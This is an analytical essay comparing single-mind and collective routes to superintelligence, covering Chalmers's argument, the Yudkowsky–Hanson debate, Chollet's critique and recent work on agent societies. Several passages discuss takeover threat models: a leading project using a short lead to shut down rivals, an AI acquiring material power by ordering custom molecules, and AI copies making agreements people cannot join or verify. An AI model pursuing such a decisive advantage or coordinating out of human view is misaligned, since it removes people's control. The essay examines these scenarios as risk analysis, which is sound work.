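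Vinge thought that bandwidth might one day determine where a self ends, and digital minds can have far more of it than people do. Genewein and colleagues explain that identical AI systems can pool what they learn by averaging the adjustments training makes to each. A thousand such systems could act separately while each learned from the experience of all. Pooling experience has limits, because studying a record of someone else's decisions does not always teach what making them would. Genewein and colleagues also cite N. Lawrence's argument that low bandwidth can be useful. People can tell one another so little at a time that they have to form deep internal models and compress what they know into abstractions, which a machine with enormous bandwidth might never need to do.

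If a group's members can disagree, that is evidence that the group is many minds rather than one. Disagreement is also one of the main reasons to have a group, since a member who thinks differently may notice a mistake. But the more completely members share their memories and goals, the less likely they are to disagree, so tighter integration may make a group both faster and less able to catch its own mistakes.

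How we count minds can reasonably depend on why we are counting. Someone who wants to know whether a second opinion adds anything should ask whether the two parts can make different mistakes. Someone who fears that a system might turn against its operators should ask whether its parts share goals, because a million separate minds with the same hostile goal could be as dangerous as one.

### Hard cases

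The four features apply to some disputed cases as follows:

| Case | Shared goals | Shared memory | Bandwidth | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thousand human experts | A common project, but separate careers | Documents and a common education | Low | Easy |
| A million copies of one model | Probably similar | The same training, but separate experiences unless they pool them | Potentially very high | Possible, but they may share the same blind spots |
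| One model with several internal perspectives | One problem to solve | One transcript | Each perspective draws on the whole transcript | Within the transcript only |
| People with AI assistants | Often different | Partly shared | Low on the human side | Easy |

The thousand experts are not a collective superintelligence, although they can beat any individual on large projects that are easy to divide. They are fewer than the staff of many universities, and at most a tenth of the number of experts in the standard that Genewein and colleagues propose.

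Copies of a single AI model are harder to classify. Amodei describes a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works at 10 to 100 times human speed and runs as millions of copies, which can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" but introduces it as "an AI model", which leaves unclear whether the copies count as many minds or one.

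If such a system existed, it would be a speed superintelligence by Bostrom's definition and very probably a collective one. A million copies at ten times human speed would do ten million person-years of thinking in a year. Thirty thousand experts do 300,000 person-years in a decade, which the copies would match in about eleven days. This comparison covers only the amount of labour, and Amdahl's law applies to copies too. It is less certain that the system would be a quality superintelligence, because it would have to be vastly smarter than a Nobel laureate, not just smarter.

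In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei expands the analogy to a country of 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. He admits that the analogy is imperfect, because the geniuses' motives could range from complete obedience to something strange and alien. It is also imperfect because copies of one model share the same training, while people have different upbringings. Amodei suggests that developers might fine-tune different groups of copies for particular tasks, which would restore some of the variety. Without that variety, 50 million copies might provide far fewer than 50 million independent opinions.

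The boundary is less clear when the variety is inside one model. Evans and colleagues report that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, produce something like a debate between different perspectives. They call this a "society of thought", and say that strengthening the conversation makes the models more accurate. That is evidence that the debate helps, but it does not show that several intellects are taking part, since one novelist can write a convincing argument between six characters. The perspectives share one model and one transcript, and none can investigate the matter alone, so it seems best to count this as one mind that uses a social method.

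The number of minds changes if the model starts separate copies, gives each its own task and later combines their results, as Evans and colleagues say AI agents can now do. The copies are a small group while they work, because each has information the others lack and can reach a different conclusion. When only the combined result remains, there may be one mind again. Such a system has no fixed number of minds, so any count applies only to a particular moment.

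People with AI assistants are usually an example of intelligence amplification. Evans and colleagues call combinations of people and AI "centaurs", a term that covers both one person directing many agents and one AI serving many people. One person with an assistant is too small a group to count as a collective superintelligence under Bostrom's definition, however capable the assistant is. A whole profession with assistants could qualify if it vastly outperformed the institutions of the early twenty-first century. It would not need to outperform rival professions with the same assistants, because Bostrom's definition compares it only with institutions of that period.

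It would still be unclear how much of the achievement belonged to the group and how much to the AI. Genewein and colleagues consider an alternative definition of superintelligence that compares the AI working alone with the AI working alongside a large group of people. If performance is virtually the same, the people no longer add anything to the thinking, and it would be misleading to call the arrangement a collective of people and machines. They reject this as their main definition, partly because people might still have to decide which results were worth having. People could therefore keep control of a system's aims after they had stopped contributing to its intelligence.

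## The case that one mind would pull ahead

One AI system could outgrow the others before many minds had the chance to form a superintelligence together. Anyone who expects this has to show both that AI systems can build better AI systems for many rounds and that the gains will stay with whichever system starts first. The philosopher David Chalmers set out the first part step by step. The second part is mainly Yudkowsky's, and Hanson has argued against it since 2008.

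### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, rebuilt Good's inference so that critics would have to say which step they reject. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument runs:

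1. People will build AI within centuries.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades.
4. Therefore AI++ will arrive within centuries.

All three premises include the condition "absent defeaters", which allows for obstacles such as a disaster. The loose deadlines make the conclusion far more cautious than Vinge's forecast. Chalmers wrote that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him.

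Chalmers supports the first premise in two ways. The brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should manage it much faster. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because evolution may have needed extraordinary luck, and intelligent observers would exist only on planets where that luck occurred. Partly for this reason, he gave the argument a secondary role in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012).

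The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction already creates human-level intelligence, but doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain simulation has the same limitation, since a perfect simulation of an ordinary brain is still an ordinary mind. But someone with a learning algorithm that reaches human level can probably improve it or train it for longer. More had pointed out that human-level researchers already exist and have not made themselves much smarter. The distinction gives Chalmers an answer, which is that these researchers come from a method they can't easily extend.

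The argument depends most on its third premise. Chalmers imagines a series of systems in which each designs the next, and each is more intelligent than its designer by at least a fixed step. The series continues only if more intelligent systems are correspondingly better at designing intelligent systems, an assumption he calls the proportionality thesis. Suppose that AI++ requires 100 times human intelligence and that every system is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer. The series then reaches that level in 49 generations. But if the gain halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21 per cent above its starting point.

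Chalmers considered such diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. He replied that small differences in ability can make large differences to what a designer produces, since Turing helped to invent the computer while an average person designs nothing of importance. That shows that better designers design better things, but not that those things are themselves better designers. A teacher at one of his talks illustrated this gap with a parody. If people could train a "superteacher" better than any existing teacher, the superteacher could train still better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects one, presumably because pupils' brains limit what teaching can do. AI design may escape that limit. But Chalmers was disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his paper concentrated on the proportionality thesis.

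His defeaters are anything that stops systems from using their abilities, such as a disaster, a shortage of resources, deliberate prevention or a lack of interest. He thought motives were the most likely obstacle. People might decide not to build AI+, or an AI+ might conclude that a more intelligent successor was not in its interests. A single AI+ that greatly valued building better ones could overcome this reluctance if it came first, but other AI+ systems might hold it back if it came later.

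Apart from that remark, the argument doesn't depend on how many systems there are. Each member of the series could be a population of machines, and Chalmers counts people as AI+ if implants or other technology extend their thinking far enough. His argument also has the same gap as Good's, because an AI+ that outthinks any one human may still be a worse designer than the team that built it. So the argument gives some reason to expect an intelligence explosion, but it doesn't show whether the explosion would be confined to one system.

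### What people can do and chimpanzees can't

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asks how much ability a system gains by using its existing ability to improve itself. He bases much of his case for large gains on human evolution. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzees', but he thinks most of the difference in ability comes from how the brains work rather than from their size. More chimpanzees, or better-connected ones, would probably not have landed on the Moon as humans did. He considers the claim that chimpanzees might not understand linear algebra in a million years even if they could pass skills directly from brain to brain.

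Yudkowsky also finds no sign that each improvement was much harder for evolution than the last. The human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. If better wiring had only let our ancestors do the same thinking with less energy, natural selection should have shrunk their brains to save food. Their brains grew instead, so extra thinking must still have been worth the energy. Evolution worked by random mutation and selection, so he argues that researchers who can improve their own intelligence deliberately should do far better.

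But people also outnumber chimpanzees and can tell one another what they have learned. Yudkowsky debates this with an imaginary opponent, who argues that if numbers and language produced most of the human advantage, we can learn little from the Moon landing about what a better brain can do. And if the ability to accumulate knowledge is a threshold, a species can cross it only once, so AI could not repeat the gain. Yudkowsky replies that people may be barely over the threshold, since they can't copy a complete skill from one head to another or duplicate Einstein a thousand times. The opponent answers that a little accumulation may bring most of the benefit. Yudkowsky accepts that he can't settle this from the record of growth alone, but he strongly doubts that we have already crossed all the big thresholds.

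That doubt is reasonable, though the comparison favours a lone mind less than it first seems to. Chimpanzees are good evidence that more minds of the same kind may not be enough, but a single human raised among them would not have reached the Moon either. Better brains and better communication developed together, so we can't tell how much either would have achieved alone.

Yudkowsky also argues that groups of people waste much of their thinking, because a person who understands something has to put it into words and each listener has to rebuild the thought from them. His example is Garry Kasparov's 1999 internet chess game against a "World Team". More than 50,000 people took part at least once, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move. Four young chess stars coordinated them, and a fifth master advised. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months. By Yudkowsky's rough count, the team had about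 10¹⁸ connections between neurons, compared with Kasparov's 10¹⁴. Machines in the team's position could have copied the best player's skill to everyone else.

The evidence is weaker than the numbers make it look. Yudkowsky says in a footnote that Kasparov had apparently been reading the team's forums, so he knew what his opponents were thinking while they didn't know what he was thinking. Yudkowsky also believes that the team played far better than its strongest members would have alone, so it gained from working together even though it was inefficient for its size. The ability to copy skills gives machines an advantage over people but doesn't give one machine an advantage over many, because 5,000 machines that shared one player's skill would still be a group.

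### Machines that can rewrite themselves

People have used each invention to help produce the next, from farming to computers, but no invention has let them enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. A machine could improve its own intelligence by rewriting its code, moving to more hardware or both, and then use that intelligence to make further improvements. Yudkowsky therefore expects its growth to be much steeper than anything in human history.

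The speed of self-improvement depends on how long each round takes as well as on how much it yields. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 more. If all of them had come out immediately, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. But about 0.6 per cent came out late, and the reaction could not keep going without them, so it doubled every two minutes. This gave Fermi time to watch it climb and shut it down after 28 minutes.

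If an AI system needed new chip factories for each round of self-improvement, the wait would slow the process, much as delayed neutrons slow a nuclear chain reaction, and people would have years to react. If it needed only better code or rented computers, a round might take days or less. Yudkowsky expects the second case because he thinks better algorithms matter more than faster processors, and that a system looking for the quickest return would try them first.

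Experiments might still slow the system down. Yudkowsky concedes that faster thinking would do little for astronomers waiting for telescope time. But most laboratories close at night, and he infers from this that thinking, rather than equipment, limits most fields. That inference is weak, because much laboratory equipment needs operators, who also have to sleep. His better reply is that a fast system would look for ways around the delay. In his scenario, it learns to predict protein structures, orders custom molecules from commercial laboratories by email, and uses them to build molecular machinery and then better computers. What happens next depends mainly on the system's goals.

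### How a lead could become decisive

Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough for its holder to take control of the world. If the holder uses it to end all serious competition, the result is a "singleton", his term for a world order with one decision-maker at the top. Yudkowsky describes how a project only seven days ahead might reach that point. If its abilities rise sharply within the week, it can shut down or restrict its rivals before they catch up.

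Some simple arithmetic shows when seven days would matter. Suppose that two projects follow the same curve, with one running a time L behind the other. If ability doubles in every period T, the leader always has

2^(L/T)

times the follower's ability. The advantage then depends on the doubling time as follows:

| Ability doubles every | With a seven-day lead | With a three-month lead |
|---|---|---|
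| Year | 1.3 per cent | 19 per cent |
| Month | 18 per cent | Eightfold |
| Day | 128-fold | About 10²⁷-fold |

A lead that hardly matters while progress is slow can therefore become overwhelming when progress speeds up, even if the follower falls no further behind in time. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) gives this as one of the dangers of recursive self-improvement, which would widen the capability gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind and make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

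Nobody knows how large the advantage would have to be. A country can't always conquer a neighbour with an economy one-eighth the size, because defence may be easier than attack. The arithmetic also leaves out anything the follower might learn from the leader.

A singleton doesn't have to be one mind either. Yudkowsky writes "agency" instead of "agent" to include well-coordinated groups. The winning project might consist of a million copies with the same goal, which would be a single power even if we had good reason to count them as a million minds.

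### Hanson's economy of small innovations

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008, with guest posts by James Miller and Carl Shulman. According to Dai and Crowley in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, a live debate followed in June 2011, and Hanson returned to the subject in 2014.

Hanson thought the AI revolution would resemble the agricultural and industrial ones. As *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises his view, various people invent and improve various technologies over decades or centuries, and each technology gives inventors a starting point for others, as gears did for the steam engine and the steam engine did for railways. Yudkowsky sets out the economic reasoning in more detail, though he notes that Hanson had not confirmed that the account was fair:

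1. Billions of people contribute to the world economy, and no one of them makes more than a tiny fraction of the progress in computer science.
2. The first human-level AI systems would be expensive and would do only a small part of the world's thinking.
3. Each system would therefore gain far more from improvements made elsewhere than from its own.
4. The owner of an improvement would usually earn more by selling it widely than by keeping it secret, just as Stephen King earns more by selling a novel to hundreds of thousands of readers than by keeping it to himself.
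5. Improvements would therefore spread, laggards would catch up cheaply, and the whole economy would speed up without any one project leaving the rest behind.

The argument depends mostly on its third step. That step can be true even if AI systems are excellent at improving AI, because a system that makes one improvement a day still gains more from its neighbours than from its own work if they make a thousand and share them.

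Trade of this kind requires AI systems similar enough to use one another's improvements. Hanson expected systems to become more alike as successful techniques displaced the many odd designs of the time. The history of nations supports him. Although knowledge helps to produce more knowledge, the most advanced country does not keep pulling further ahead, because others import what it learns. When Yudkowsky wrote, China's economy was growing by about 8 per cent a year and Australia's by about 3. Our ancestors left the chimpanzees behind, but none of their genetic improvements passed to chimpanzees.

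Yudkowsky reports Hanson's 1998 prediction that machine intelligence would eventually make the world economy grow with a doubling time of between a month and a year. At a doubling every month, a project with a three-month lead would be eight times as capable as a rival that could not copy it. So even on Hanson's forecast, his conclusion depends on improvements continuing to spread quickly.

Hanson later made the opposite objection, that Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to be significant because ordinary growth would produce enormous increases in intelligence anyway. Chalmers answered that this would take too long. Average scores on intelligence tests rise by about three points a decade, which would add 90 points in 300 years and reach AI+ at best. He allowed that culture and the economy are more powerful sources of growth, and that the intelligence of human communities may have increased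 over 100,000 years by as much as the difference between a mouse and a human. But he saw no reason to expect the same growth within centuries. In this exchange Hanson treats society itself as becoming more intelligent, whereas Chalmers is mainly interested in the systems that society builds.

Yudkowsky's main answer to Hanson is that an improvement could be so valuable that its owner wouldn't sell it at any price. As an extreme case, he imagines a trick that produces superintelligence five seconds after someone finds it. No rival is likely to find it in the same five seconds, and the finder has no reason to sell. He doesn't think this is plausible, but it shows that ordinary market behavior would no longer apply if the returns were high enough. He also thought AI designs were still too different for one system to use much of another's code.

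He adds that even if AI systems did trade freely, people might not share in the growth, because nobody can install a new algorithm in a human brain. He compares people in such a world to North Koreans, cut off from goods that everyone else can buy. This is a serious worry, but it supports Hanson on whether one mind or many would pull ahead, because in this scenario a whole economy of machines leaves people behind.

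Yudkowsky took the many-sided scenario more seriously because of Hanson's argument and because open-source chess programs had progressed faster when their developers shared improvements. He still expected a single winner, mainly because he expected the returns to be very large. Hanson's argument is stronger as long as a project needs other people's chips, ideas and money, while Yudkowsky's is stronger if a system can gain more by working on itself than it could buy or copy. Neither of them could measure which condition holds, and Yudkowsky presented the size of the returns as an open problem.

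### The argument in 2025 and 2026

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the danger in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They warn every developer, because they think the outcome would be the same whoever built superintelligence first. Their central scenario still follows one AI, though it runs as many copies at once.

Other writers on the intelligence explosion rely less on a single mind. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to accelerate research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years, and it lists AI-enabled autocracies among the dangers. A ruler could rely on a large workforce of AI systems as easily as on one brilliant machine. Ord uses the term "recursive self-improvement" even when people still do almost all the work, and his winner-take-all warning concerns a leader and a close rival rather than a lone inventor.

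Ord also points out that in some recent models of an intelligence explosion, AI systems that are already as good as human researchers become more efficient rather than smarter, so the same computers can do the work of more and more researchers. He calls this a "labour explosion". Chalmers made a similar argument in 2012, saying that even if AI could never become much cleverer than people, greater speed and numbers might produce something that achieved in a second what the Manhattan Project's hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years. If a labour explosion gives one company a decisive lead, that company's AI workforce will have pulled ahead, rather than a single mind.

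Yudkowsky's 2013 scenario treated predicting protein structures as a point at which an AI might gain great material power. In 2020 AlphaFold, a specialised program from the AI company DeepMind, largely solved that problem, but it did not improve itself, and DeepMind later made its predictions freely available. Yudkowsky had offered proteins only as an example, and designing molecular machines is much harder than predicting how a protein folds. Still, the outcome looks more like Hanson's world, in which different abilities come from separate tools and the results spread.

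Yudkowsky has acknowledged that deep learning, the method behind today's leading systems, scaled and generalised much faster and earlier than he had suggested when arguing with Hanson. He takes this to show that reality can be more extreme than his forecasts. But the method also needs enormous amounts of computing power, so the slow work of building chip factories and data centres matters more than he expected.

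Several developers now have models that work in similar ways and can do similar things, which in one respect counts against a single winner. Yudkowsky's view would be strongest if AI designs stayed too different to share improvements and the first system to take off did so through an insight no other project had. Hanson's prediction that designs would become more alike has held up better. A project that relies on widely known methods is less likely to overtake the others unexpectedly from far behind.

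The similarity of rival developers' models today is weak evidence about what would happen after a takeoff began. If abilities double every year, a developer three months behind has a model nearly as good as the leader's. If abilities doubled every month, the same delay would leave it with an eighth of the leader's ability. Similar models also don't prove that rivals share their improvements, since companies can keep their best methods secret and still make the same discoveries independently.

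Similarity might even help the systems act together. Yudkowsky suggests that software minds able to read one another's source code could make agreements that people could neither join nor verify. Systems from rival companies might then act as one power, even if none of them had pulled ahead.

Tracking how the gap between developers changes as AI takes over more of the research would give better evidence of whether one will pull ahead than comparing their models today. If the second developer stays three months behind while progress becomes ten times faster, it will fall much further behind in ability, as Yudkowsky and Ord fear. But if AI also helps it copy the leader ten times faster, the gap may shrink to about nine days, and the leader will be no further ahead in ability than before.

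## The case that intelligence explodes through societies

If AI developers keep learning from one another, the whole network of developers, models and users improves together, and no single system gets far ahead. Hanson defended this as a claim about markets. Other writers argue more broadly that intelligence has always grown through societies, so the next great leap should come from a society of people and AI agents. The idea goes back at least to the early 1960s, when it was a practical plan for making organisations cleverer.

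### Engelbart's bootstrapping

In 1951, the engineer Douglas Engelbart committed himself to helping people deal with problems that were becoming too complex and urgent for them, as he recalled in *Boosting our Collective IQ* (1995). He pictured people working together at screens connected to a computer. By 1962, at the Stanford Research Institute, he had a "conceptual framework" for augmenting the human intellect. It led to shared-screen conferencing and to the computer mouse, which is his best-known invention but which he regarded as a by-product.

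Engelbart coined the term "collective IQ" for how well people can work together on important challenges. The Doug Engelbart Institute says that a group's collective IQ depends largely on how its members work together and on the memory they share, unlike a person's IQ, which depends largely on the brain they were born with. It also says there is "no known limit" to how far a group can raise its collective IQ. But without an agreed scale, nobody could tell whether a group was approaching a limit.

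He thought tools had to develop together with people's skills, knowledge and procedures. For example, a searchable archive of past projects is of little use to engineers who never write down what went wrong.

The most original part of Engelbart's plan was "bootstrapping". He divided an organisation's work into three activities. Activity A is its ordinary business, such as building aircraft. B improves how it does A, and C improves how it does B. According to the Doug Engelbart Institute's *Bootstrapping Organizations Into the 21st Century*, one key to an organisation's long-term vitality is to "get better and better at improving itself".

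Suppose a firm builds 100 aircraft a year, and B raises that by 10 every year. After ten years the firm builds 200. If C also makes B more effective, so that the yearly increase itself grows by 2 each year, the firm builds 290 after ten years. Growth still isn't explosive, because nothing is improving C. In Engelbart's plan, C also improves itself, because it concentrates on abilities that all three activities use. For example, a better way of recording lessons helps both the people who build aircraft and the people looking for better ways to record lessons.

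Most improvements don't feed back like this. The Doug Engelbart Institute doesn't count a team that improves cattle ranching as bootstrapping, because the team can't use better ranching to do its own work. But a team that develops collaboration software can use each version to develop the next.

Engelbart's own group tried this. It developed a system called NLS for 13 years, and a commercial version ran for another 12, with more than 20 mainframe servers at its peak. He believed it "truly transformed" how people worked in the organisations that piloted it. Even if he was right, that doesn't show that each round of improvement came faster than the last. In *Toward High-Performance Organizations*, Engelbart (1992) expected the necessary changes to be massive and the complexity of making them "daunting".

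### Metaman and the global brain

Gregory Stock applied a similar idea to the whole species in his 1993 book *Metaman*. He described humanity and its technology as one organism, with individual people as its cells, libraries as its memory, transport as its nervous system and the mass media as its consciousness. Stock expected Metaman to develop faster and faster, and perhaps to reproduce into space, and he welcomed its growth. The reviewer Kenneth Haygood complained that Stock gave only evidence that supported his points and did not examine what might interfere with them. The comparison also does little to explain how the organism could solve a problem that its cells couldn't.

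The Belgian cyberneticist Francis Heylighen came closer to describing a mechanism. His "global brain" is the worldwide network of people and computers, which becomes more like a brain as it stores more information and takes over coordination from traditional organisations. In the 1990s he and Johan Bollen worked on web links that grow stronger the more often readers follow them, as connections between neurons do with use. If many readers go from page A to page B and then to page C, the network adds a direct link from A to C. The network becomes better organised even if none of its readers understands how. This is a form of group learning, but making discoveries requires much more than learning which pages belong together.

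### Why no mind would improve alone

Engelbart, Stock and Heylighen thought that groups could become much more intelligent. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras neural network software, argued in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" that a mind can't do so by itself. Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded.

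Chollet wrote that children who grow up outside human culture never develop human intelligence, and that a gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have spoken a language of fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read. He concluded that most human intelligence lies outside our brains, in books, computers, science and other people. In his view, no individual can build an AI, but a civilisation might after countless people have contributed. Like any of us, a superhuman AI would help civilisation to build the next AI, but it could not build one greater than itself alone.

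The science fiction writer Ted Chiang reached a similar conclusion in a 2021 *New Yorker* essay, "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter". According to Olsen, in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, Chiang thought that an intelligence explosion became less plausible the more closely one examined its assumptions. One of his examples was a compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form a computer can run. A slow compiler that produces fast programs can translate itself into a fast compiler, but translating itself again only produces the same compiler. But Chiang accepted that human civilisation as a whole improves itself recursively. *Until Its Time Comes*, a critical response to the essay, mostly agrees with him on this point.

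The compiler shows that a program can work on itself without getting better at it. But a compiler only translates code, while an AI that could do research would look for new designs, so the example doesn't show that such an AI would also fail to improve.

A more practical reason to expect an AI to depend on others is that making one tool takes many others. As *When Machines Improve Machines* puts it, people build and improve tools with an enormous conglomerate of existing ones, and each new tool usually joins the set. An AI that wanted better chips would need the machines that etch them, the factories that make those machines, and so on. It could eventually take over this work, but until then its progress would depend on everybody else's.

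### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky asked why a limit on what one person can do should also limit one AI. People need large groups and a long time to build an AI, but evolution didn't design their brains for the task. An AI might have a larger and faster brain and a direct connection to its own computers. His best example was AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. Human players had built up their knowledge of Go over many generations and stored it in books, game records and the minds of other players. AlphaGo Zero started from the rules, played against itself for three days and surpassed all of them.

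The Go example shows that a single system can overtake what a civilisation has learned about a game. It is less clear that the same could happen in science, because a program can play millions of games of Go entirely on a computer, and the rules always settle who won. Chollet's argument is stronger where knowledge comes from slow experiments whose results are hard to interpret.

Chollet also claimed that our brains had never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky replied with a thought experiment in which AI researchers think a thousand times faster but still have to wait for their computers. He guessed that progress might then be 50 times faster. By Amdahl's law, this implies that everything except thinking takes only about 2 per cent of the time, which seems low for a field that relies on large training runs. Yudkowsky partly allowed for this by assuming that the researchers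 would choose smaller experiments. But even if computing took half the time, faster thinking would nearly double the rate of progress, so Chollet's claim is too strong.

Another problem with Chollet's argument, and a more important one for comparing one mind with many, is that he pictured the superhuman AI as one more individual in human society. An AI can be copied, so a company with enough computers could run a million copies as researchers who read and build on one another's work. If intelligence needs a society, those copies would be one. The company would still need electricity, chips and experimental results from outside, but it might not need anyone else's ideas.

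Chollet and Chiang both argued against an intelligence explosion on the grounds that civilisation as a whole improves itself. Chollet thought that this process had produced only linear progress, because whenever one part of the system improves, bottlenecks appear elsewhere. Yudkowsky pointed to the exponential growth of the world economy. He broadly agreed with Chollet about recent science, but he blamed human bureaucracy and did not expect a unified AI to have the same trouble. So someone can accept that intelligence grows through societies and still doubt that it explodes. Anyone who expects an explosion through societies has to explain why the next society would grow so much faster than ours has.

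### Evolutionary transitions

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, bases his explanation on the history of life. His book *What Is Intelligence?* takes up the theory of "major evolutionary transitions", which the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry set out in the 1990s. As he summarises it in Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of the book, these transitions have three features:

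- Smaller entities that could once reproduce independently join into a larger one and can then reproduce only as part of it.
- They divide the labour among themselves, which makes the whole more efficient.
- New ways of storing and passing on information develop to support the whole.

Maynard Smith and Szathmáry list eight major transitions in evolution. They include simple cells joining to form complex ones, single cells forming animals and plants, and solitary insects forming colonies. The last is the change from primate societies to human ones with language. Agüera y Arcas adds farming, cities and industry, and thinks AI may be next. He argues that transitions come faster over time because each one produces a better learner, and that this is why culture changes so much faster than genes. That would explain why an AI society might grow faster than ours.

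AI fits two of the three features fairly well. People and AI systems divide work between them, and a trained model is a new way to store and pass on information. AI doesn't fit the third, because people can still have children without it. Agüera y Arcas would point to how dependent we have become on machines. In 1924, when half of American homes had no electricity, the country would have survived a weapon that destroyed all its electronics, but he thinks the same weapon would cause mass death today. Most of that dependence arose before modern AI, so AI looks at most like the beginning of a transition.

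*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, which he wrote with James Evans and Benjamin Bratton, draws a stronger conclusion from the same history. They argue that each earlier intelligence explosion created a new social unit that could think, rather than upgrading individual brains. Language let knowledge build up across generations without anyone having to rediscover all of it, which the psychologist Michael Tomasello calls the "cultural ratchet". Writing, law and bureaucracy then let institutions plan over longer periods than any of their members could.

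The argument works well for writing and law, but not for the origin of human intelligence, because our ancestors' brains grew enormously. Evans and colleagues say that primate intelligence increased with the size of social groups, not with the difficulty of the habitat. But the work they cite, by the anthropologist Robin Dunbar, links larger groups to larger brains. On that theory, social life created a need for more intelligence, and evolution met it partly by giving individuals larger brains.

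Human brains have hardly changed since the invention of writing, so nearly all the progress since then had to come from tools, institutions and larger populations. That history therefore can't show whether better brains would have mattered more, just as a race between cars with identical engines can't show how much engines matter.

In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky compares people to cars of the same make and model. Because sexual reproduction mixes genes, a complicated new ability can't easily appear in one person. If an ability needs ten genetic parts and each part is present in half the population, only about one person in a thousand will have all ten. The differences between an ordinary person and a genius are therefore small compared with those that might exist between kinds of mind. Engineers can redesign an AI system with each version, so AI may be the first case since the origin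 of our species in which minds change as quickly as their society.

### From social data to mixed societies

Evans and colleagues next argue that AI is already social in origin, because language models learn from an enormous record of people explaining things, arguing and telling stories. They describe each of a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, as a "compressed residue" of communication. To show how much this record contains, Agüera y Arcas observes that a random city dweller probably can't hunt, open a coconut or explain a flush toilet, but a language model can tell you about all three.

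This explains where the models' knowledge came from, but it doesn't follow that their future knowledge must come from the same source. A mathematician learns from teachers and may then spend years proving a theorem alone. The first version of AlphaGo learned from records of human games, and its successor did better without them.

Their main prediction is that more powerful AI will come from "composing richer social systems", not from building one colossal machine. They note that reasoning models produce something like an internal debate, and that researchers have hardly begun to apply social science research on teams to AI. They see Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as an early sign of this future. They expect eight billion people to interact with hundreds of billions and eventually trillions of agents, and intelligence would then grow "like a city".

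Cities do grow without one mind in charge, and their inhabitants can accomplish things together that none could alone. But a society with one trillion agents would have 125 of them for every person, which raises the question of what part people would play. Evans and colleagues write that humans "remain in the loop". They may be right that people will keep important roles, such as setting goals, but people would have to arrange this, because the fact that earlier societies consisted of people doesn't guarantee it.

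### Vinge's place in the argument

Evans and colleagues reject the idea of a single, titanic mind that improves itself to godlike intelligence. They cite Vinge's 1993 essay for the word "singularity" and Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* for the titanic mind, but neither work is a good example of the idea they reject. In his abstract, Vinge predicts "superhuman intelligence" without saying that it will be a machine, and most of his routes to it involve people. Kurzweil expected people to merge with their machines.

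The view they reject is closer to the views of Good and Yudkowsky, but their paper cites neither. This makes the idea of a plural explosion look newer than it is, since Vinge had already written about group minds, though it doesn't affect the case for one.

Vinge saw the Singularity as a break with the past, but Evans and colleagues describe another step in a series that began before our species did. They write that "the intelligence explosion is already here", in reasoning models and in professions that work with AI. Agüera y Arcas goes further and calls humanity "already collectively superintelligent". That is true compared with one person, but not by Bostrom's standard.

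### When many agents act as one

Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet also contains the simplest objection to the distinction. He wrote that it hardly matters whether we imagine "a hundred agents or a single agency", as long as the system pursues its goals coherently when seen from outside.

He is right about the danger, but only if the agents agree. Evans and colleagues call conflict between perspectives a resource, and they attribute much of a society's value to it. A group that argues may think better than one that doesn't, but it is also less likely to act together. If diversity turns out to be important for intelligence, the most capable societies might be hard to unite behind a bad goal. That protection disappears if copies of one model can coordinate just as well.

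There are good reasons to expect AIs to coordinate more easily than people. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) point out that digital agents can communicate at very high bandwidth and that one coordinator could deal directly with every member. Agents that are copies of the same model may also have fewer conflicting aims. A human organisation needs layers of managers because nobody can talk to 10,000 people a day. An AI organisation might need only one layer, which could let it change direction much faster than a government or company.

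### General intelligence from specialised agents

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind use the term "patchwork AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for a network of agents that can do everything people routinely do, although no single agent can. In their example, several agents produce a financial report that none of them could write alone. The first agent receives the request and asks a second to find market news and company filings. A third extracts the revenue and income figures, and a fourth writes code to analyse the trends. The first agent then puts the results together.

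Tomašev and colleagues expect such networks to form for economic reasons. The most powerful models cost too much for most tasks, so businesses often choose cheaper ones that are good enough. This creates demand for specialists and for software that sends each task to the right one. The argument weakens if the best general models become cheap. They answer that specialists may still cost slightly less, but a small saving might not be worth the trouble of coordinating them.

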